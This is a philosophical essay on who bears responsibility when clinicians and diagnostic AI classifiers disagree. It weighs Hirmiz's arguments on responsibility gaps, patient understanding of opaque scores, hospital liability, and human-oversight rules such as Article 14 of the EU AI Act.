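Suppose the hospital board has agreed that the classifier will settle split votes. One doctor thinks a patient is ill, two think he isn't, the classifier labels him ill, and the board treats him. He turns out to have been healthy, and the treatment damages his kidneys. He can't get an explanation from the classifier, so he asks the doctors why they treated him, but two of them never thought he was ill.

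Because of cases like this, some philosophers argue that people should make the final decision even when a system is more accurate than they are.

### Being a superior and being treated as one

Hirmiz denies that AI systems are epistemic superiors, and adds that clinicians shouldn't treat them as superiors even if they are, partly because doing so could leave nobody responsible for harm. The second claim can be true even if the first is false. A town can forbid an unlicensed driver to drive the school bus even if she is the best driver in town.

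Responsibility has no bearing on the first claim. If the classifier is right in 69% of its disagreements with a doctor, that figure stays the same whoever is liable for the mistakes. Lange's case for oversight is purely epistemic, so it weakens as systems become more reliable and their failures easier to detect, while the argument from responsibility does not.

Having the final say is also different from giving your own opinion more weight. A doctor with the final say can follow the classifier and then answer for having followed it. So even if responsibility requires a person to decide, we need a further argument to show that this person should defer less.

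### Blame by rank

The table shows who, on Hirmiz's account, would answer for harm to a patient after a clinician and the system disagree, depending on how clinicians should rank the system. Her account only implies the last entry for an inferior.

| Rank of the system | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | The clinician doesn't answer for the harm | The clinician does |
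| Inferior | The clinician answers for much or all of it | The clinician doesn't |
| Nudge | The clinician answers if she lacked sufficient reason to follow it | The clinician answers if she didn't reassess the case |

The first two rows would give doctors bad incentives. A doctor disagrees with the classifier in 26 of every 100 cases, and the classifier is right in 18 of those. If the hospital ranks it as a superior, she can avoid all blame by following it every time, even when she knows that an old lung operation explains the shadow on the film. Ranking it as an inferior lets her avoid all blame by never following it, and those 18 patients get the wrong diagnosis.

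Treating the system as a nudge avoids this because blame then depends on how the clinician reached her decision. If she follows the rule of nudge, she has met her responsibility whichever answer she chooses. So the doctor who knows about the lung operation can reject the system's answer, and a colleague who has only the film can accept it.

Hirmiz says this rule also prevents responsibility gaps, because the clinician always makes the final decision. But if a clinician follows the rule carefully and the patient still comes to harm, the clinician has done nothing wrong and the patient has nobody to blame. That may be acceptable, since careful doctors sometimes harm patients without any AI. But a hospital could make the same argument if it had carefully tested its classifier before telling doctors to defer to it.

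Blaming people according to the AI's rank also requires agreement on that rank. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, a 2025 interview study on detecting skin cancer, some clinicians compared using the AI to asking a more expert colleague, and others to asking a peer or someone less expert. If blame depended on how each clinician ranked the AI, two of them could follow the same advice about the same mole and only one would be at fault. To avoid this, the hospital would have to set the AI's rank, separately for different kinds of case.

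### The clinician's bind

Hirmiz quotes a clinician in Choudhury and Asan's study who found AI guidance "very scary" because a clinician who harms a patient is in trouble whether she followed the guidance or ignored it. In effect, this clinician expects others to treat the system as an inferior when she follows it and as a superior when she doesn't.

The law may make the doctor's dilemma worse. Kempt and Nagel note that legal liability mostly stays with the physician in charge, even when a colleague's second opinion influenced the diagnosis. They suggest this is for the practical reason that it makes clear who is liable while still encouraging doctors to consult one another. *Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment* (2020) points out that some jurisdictions require proof that a doctor didn't follow the standard of care before finding misconduct, and that AI makes this standard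 less clear. A doctor might breach it by following a classifier against her own judgment while few hospitals use one, but by ignoring the classifier once most do.

Kempt and Nagel also describe a moral burden on the physician in charge, who has to justify the final decision alone because an opaque system can't exchange reasons as a colleague can. The rule of disagreement brings in a second doctor who can share that burden. Luxton (2022) observes in *AI decision-support*, a commentary on their paper, that the rule keeps a physician in charge and assumes that a person must ultimately decide.

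But a physician can justify following a system without knowing its reasons. She can say that it has been right more than twice as often as she has in disagreements like this one, that the hospital has tested it on patients of this age, and that she found no relevant information that the system lacked. Kempt and Nagel discount track records as too general, but her other two points are about this patient, and a court could check all three. A physician who can't say anything like this has a poor defence, which seems fair.

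### Responsibility gaps

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, say a responsibility gap arises when an AI system's decision wrongs someone and no human meets the conditions for being responsible. The most discussed kind is a culpability gap, in which nobody is to blame or legally liable. In an accountability gap, doctors can't justify their decisions to patients. A gap in active responsibility can also arise when doctors become less able to meet their professional standards.

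These gaps can occur separately. The law might hold the board's doctors liable for the patient's damaged kidneys, which would close the gap in culpability. But the two who voted no still couldn't give him medical reasons for the diagnosis.

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) argues that clinicians can't transfer their accountability to an AI system. It relies on the bioethicist Edmund Pellegrino's view that a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. If that is right, the board can't blame the classifier, but it doesn't follow that some person must be to blame.

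Hirmiz discusses two philosophers who are less worried about such gaps. Peter Königs argues that if harm results from carelessness or malice, we can blame the people who were careless or malicious. A gap arises only when everyone has been careful, so gaps don't remove anyone's incentive to take care. Daniel Tigard argues that we can punish an AI system in a sense, by restricting its use or rewriting its code.

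Hirmiz replies that responsibility gaps have other bad consequences. Following the philosopher John Danaher, she expects victims to look for someone to blame anyway and to lose trust in the law if its verdict differs from theirs. A mother whose only son died because of a system's error is unlikely to accept that nobody was responsible. Unlike a natural disaster, this harm results from a decision to use the system, and Hirmiz thinks tolerating the gap would suggest that human life is trivial. She also argues that doctors check their work more carefully because they could lose their licences, and a machine can't fear that.

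If fear of punishment makes doctors more careful, their 80% accuracy already includes that benefit, so this last argument seems to count it twice. The classifier is right 90% of the time without it. Fear may still prevent harms that accuracy doesn't measure, such as rudeness or deliberate abuse. The mother's anger is harder to answer, but it doesn't make any particular doctor guilty, and Danaher himself lists scapegoating among the dangers. Hirmiz also directs these arguments mainly at systems that replace clinicians. The arguments apply to systems that give advice only if clinicians have stopped using their own judgment.

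### Mary's treatment

Patients may care less about whom to blame than about why a doctor recommends something. Bjerring and Busch, whom Hirmiz quotes, imagine Mary, a breast cancer patient who strongly prefers one treatment. An opaque system gives that treatment a much lower probability than it gives to removing both her breasts. Her doctor can explain the side effects of each treatment but doesn't know why her preferred one scored so low. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary can't make a fully informed and rational decision.

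The missing reason could matter a great deal. Suppose the treatment scored low because many earlier patients gave up its exhausting schedule. If Mary is confident she would finish it, she can reasonably discount the score. But if the treatment scored low because her type of tumour resists the drug, her determination won't help. She can't tell from the score alone which reason applies.

Mary's case is a good objection to giving patients unexplained scores. It is a weaker argument for relying on the doctor's own judgment, which may be easier to explain but less accurate. Mary could reasonably want to hear both the score and the doctor's judgment. She should also make the final decision, and a rule that leaves it to a physician won't help her if he uses that authority to press her into surgery.

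Some patients think that only a person can take responsibility for a medical opinion. *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* reports interviews with patients about AI advice on decisions such as whether someone should get an implanted defibrillator. Some thought this advice could serve as a second opinion. One strongly disagreed, saying that it was just data, like a blood test, and that a second opinion had to come from another doctor or scientist. Several said they would be more understanding of a doctor's mistake than of an AI system's.

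*Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) found a similar reluctance. Patients tended to think AI could make diagnosis more accurate, but more were hesitant about its use in their own diagnosis than were clearly in favour. Their unfamiliarity with AI may partly explain their hesitancy.

A patient who would rather risk a doctor's mistake than a machine's can reasonably choose worse odds for himself. A hospital policy based on that preference is harder to justify, because it would impose the same odds on patients who just want the most accurate diagnosis.

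### Interpreting the output together

Salloch and Eriksen (2024), in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, argue that patients should help interpret a system's output. They want doctors to treat patients as partners in reasoning, whereas discussions of medical AI usually treat them as people with preferences that doctors should take into account, or as managers of their own data. They draw on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which people who reason together are "fellow workers" and none has dictatorial authority. They also think clinicians should be able to feed their judgments back into the system's development, since a clinician who uses a tool implicitly vouches for it.

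Mary and her doctor could check the system's data about her and correct any errors or omissions. They could ask the hospital whether the score measured survival, recurrence or something else. They could also change one fact in her file, such as her age, and see whether the score changed. Mary may notice an error that her doctor would miss, because she knows her own history better than he does.

But two people who can't see why a treatment scored low won't necessarily find out by discussing it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio add that participation isn't enough if doctors don't take what patients say seriously. They discuss a system that helps doctors manage pain, where norms and practices can keep patients' knowledge from influencing what the system does. They also cite a warning from the design literature that superficial participation can hide exploitation. A hospital might point to Mary's part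 in the discussion to avoid answering for a bad recommendation. To prevent this, the hospital should make clear that helping to interpret an output doesn't make her responsible for its accuracy.

### The price of accountability

If people often use their final say to overrule correct advice, some patients will die who could have lived. Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients and overrules the classifier in a random half of the cases where she disagrees with it. She will misdiagnose about 50 more patients than if she always followed it. If one misdiagnosis in 25 is fatal, about two more patients will die. A critic can fairly ask whether those two would have agreed to let her overrule the classifier so that there would be a doctor to blame.

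The critic can add that institutions could carry the liability, an argument Kempt and Nagel describe but reject. Doctors prescribe drugs without always knowing how they work, and society accepts some risk of side effects. Compensation rules address some of the harm, and individuals accept some of the risk themselves. On this view, a system's proven accuracy also makes a physician somewhat less responsible if she follows a wrong output.

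Kempt and Nagel reply that AI systems behave but don't act, and that only actions can be explained with reasons. They conclude that a system's good track record doesn't excuse the physician from making her own diagnosis, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for a mistake.

This reply leaves out the people who run the hospital. They chose the classifier, decided which patients to use it on, and either checked its results or didn't. The hospital can answer for those actions. It is also better placed than any one doctor to find out that the classifier does badly on patients with curved spines, and if it had to compensate everyone harmed by the classifier's errors, it would have a financial reason to look. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio likewise describe control over medical AI as something developers, doctors, managers and patients can share.

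Even if the hospital compensated the patient with damaged kidneys, someone would still have to explain to him why the board treated him. Doctors might also become careless if the hospital paid for every mistake. The hospital could reduce that risk by keeping each doctor responsible for what she controls, such as telling her colleagues about the lung operation.

How much accuracy a group loses by giving accountable people the final decision depends on how well they judge when to overrule the system. A board that combines its doctors' independent votes with the classifier's output can be more accurate than the classifier alone, in which case patients lose nothing by having people decide. Patients can lose out when people override the system without being able to tell when it is wrong. Pozzi and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied harm to patients from overruling a correct AI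 output, so nobody knows how large this harm is in practice.

Responsibility is therefore a good reason to have identifiable people decide how much weight to give the AI's advice, and answer for that choice. But it gives a doctor little reason to prefer her own answer when she knows it is less likely to be right. An assembly has a further reason to make the final decision itself, because its decisions also need political legitimacy, which a compensation fund can't provide.

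### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In the passage that Pozzi and colleagues quote, the people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to decide not to use it in a particular situation or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The passage gives them a supervisor's power to refuse but doesn't require them to use it, so a board that always followed its classifier could comply if its doctors were really able to refuse. Pozzi and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which someone who dislikes algorithms overrides a reliable one.

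The duty doesn't apply yet, because a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

In September 2026, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone, so a person has to take part in the decision and not merely have the power to stop it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation is similar. According to Salloch and Eriksen, it prohibits basing decisions that significantly affect someone solely on automated processing.

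Suppose a program lists 40 warehouse workers for dismissal, and a manager signs the list after ten minutes. She could have crossed out any name, so she had the power of a supervisor, but it is doubtful whether she decided anything. A ban on decisions by AI alone would achieve little if her signature satisfied it. To contribute to the decision, she would need to look for facts missing from the program's data, such as a machine breakdown that had reduced one worker's output.

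The Montreal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for AI, requires a human to make the final decision when it affects someone's life, quality of life or reputation, if time and circumstances permit. That decision must be "free and informed". A doctor's decision is not informed if she follows a classifier without knowing where it tends to fail.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio defend a stricter standard, meaningful human control, which has two conditions. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the people involved, including patients. At least one person must also understand what the system can really do and be aware of her own moral responsibility for its behaviour. On the hospital board, such a person would know before the vote which kinds of patient the classifier tends to misclassify.
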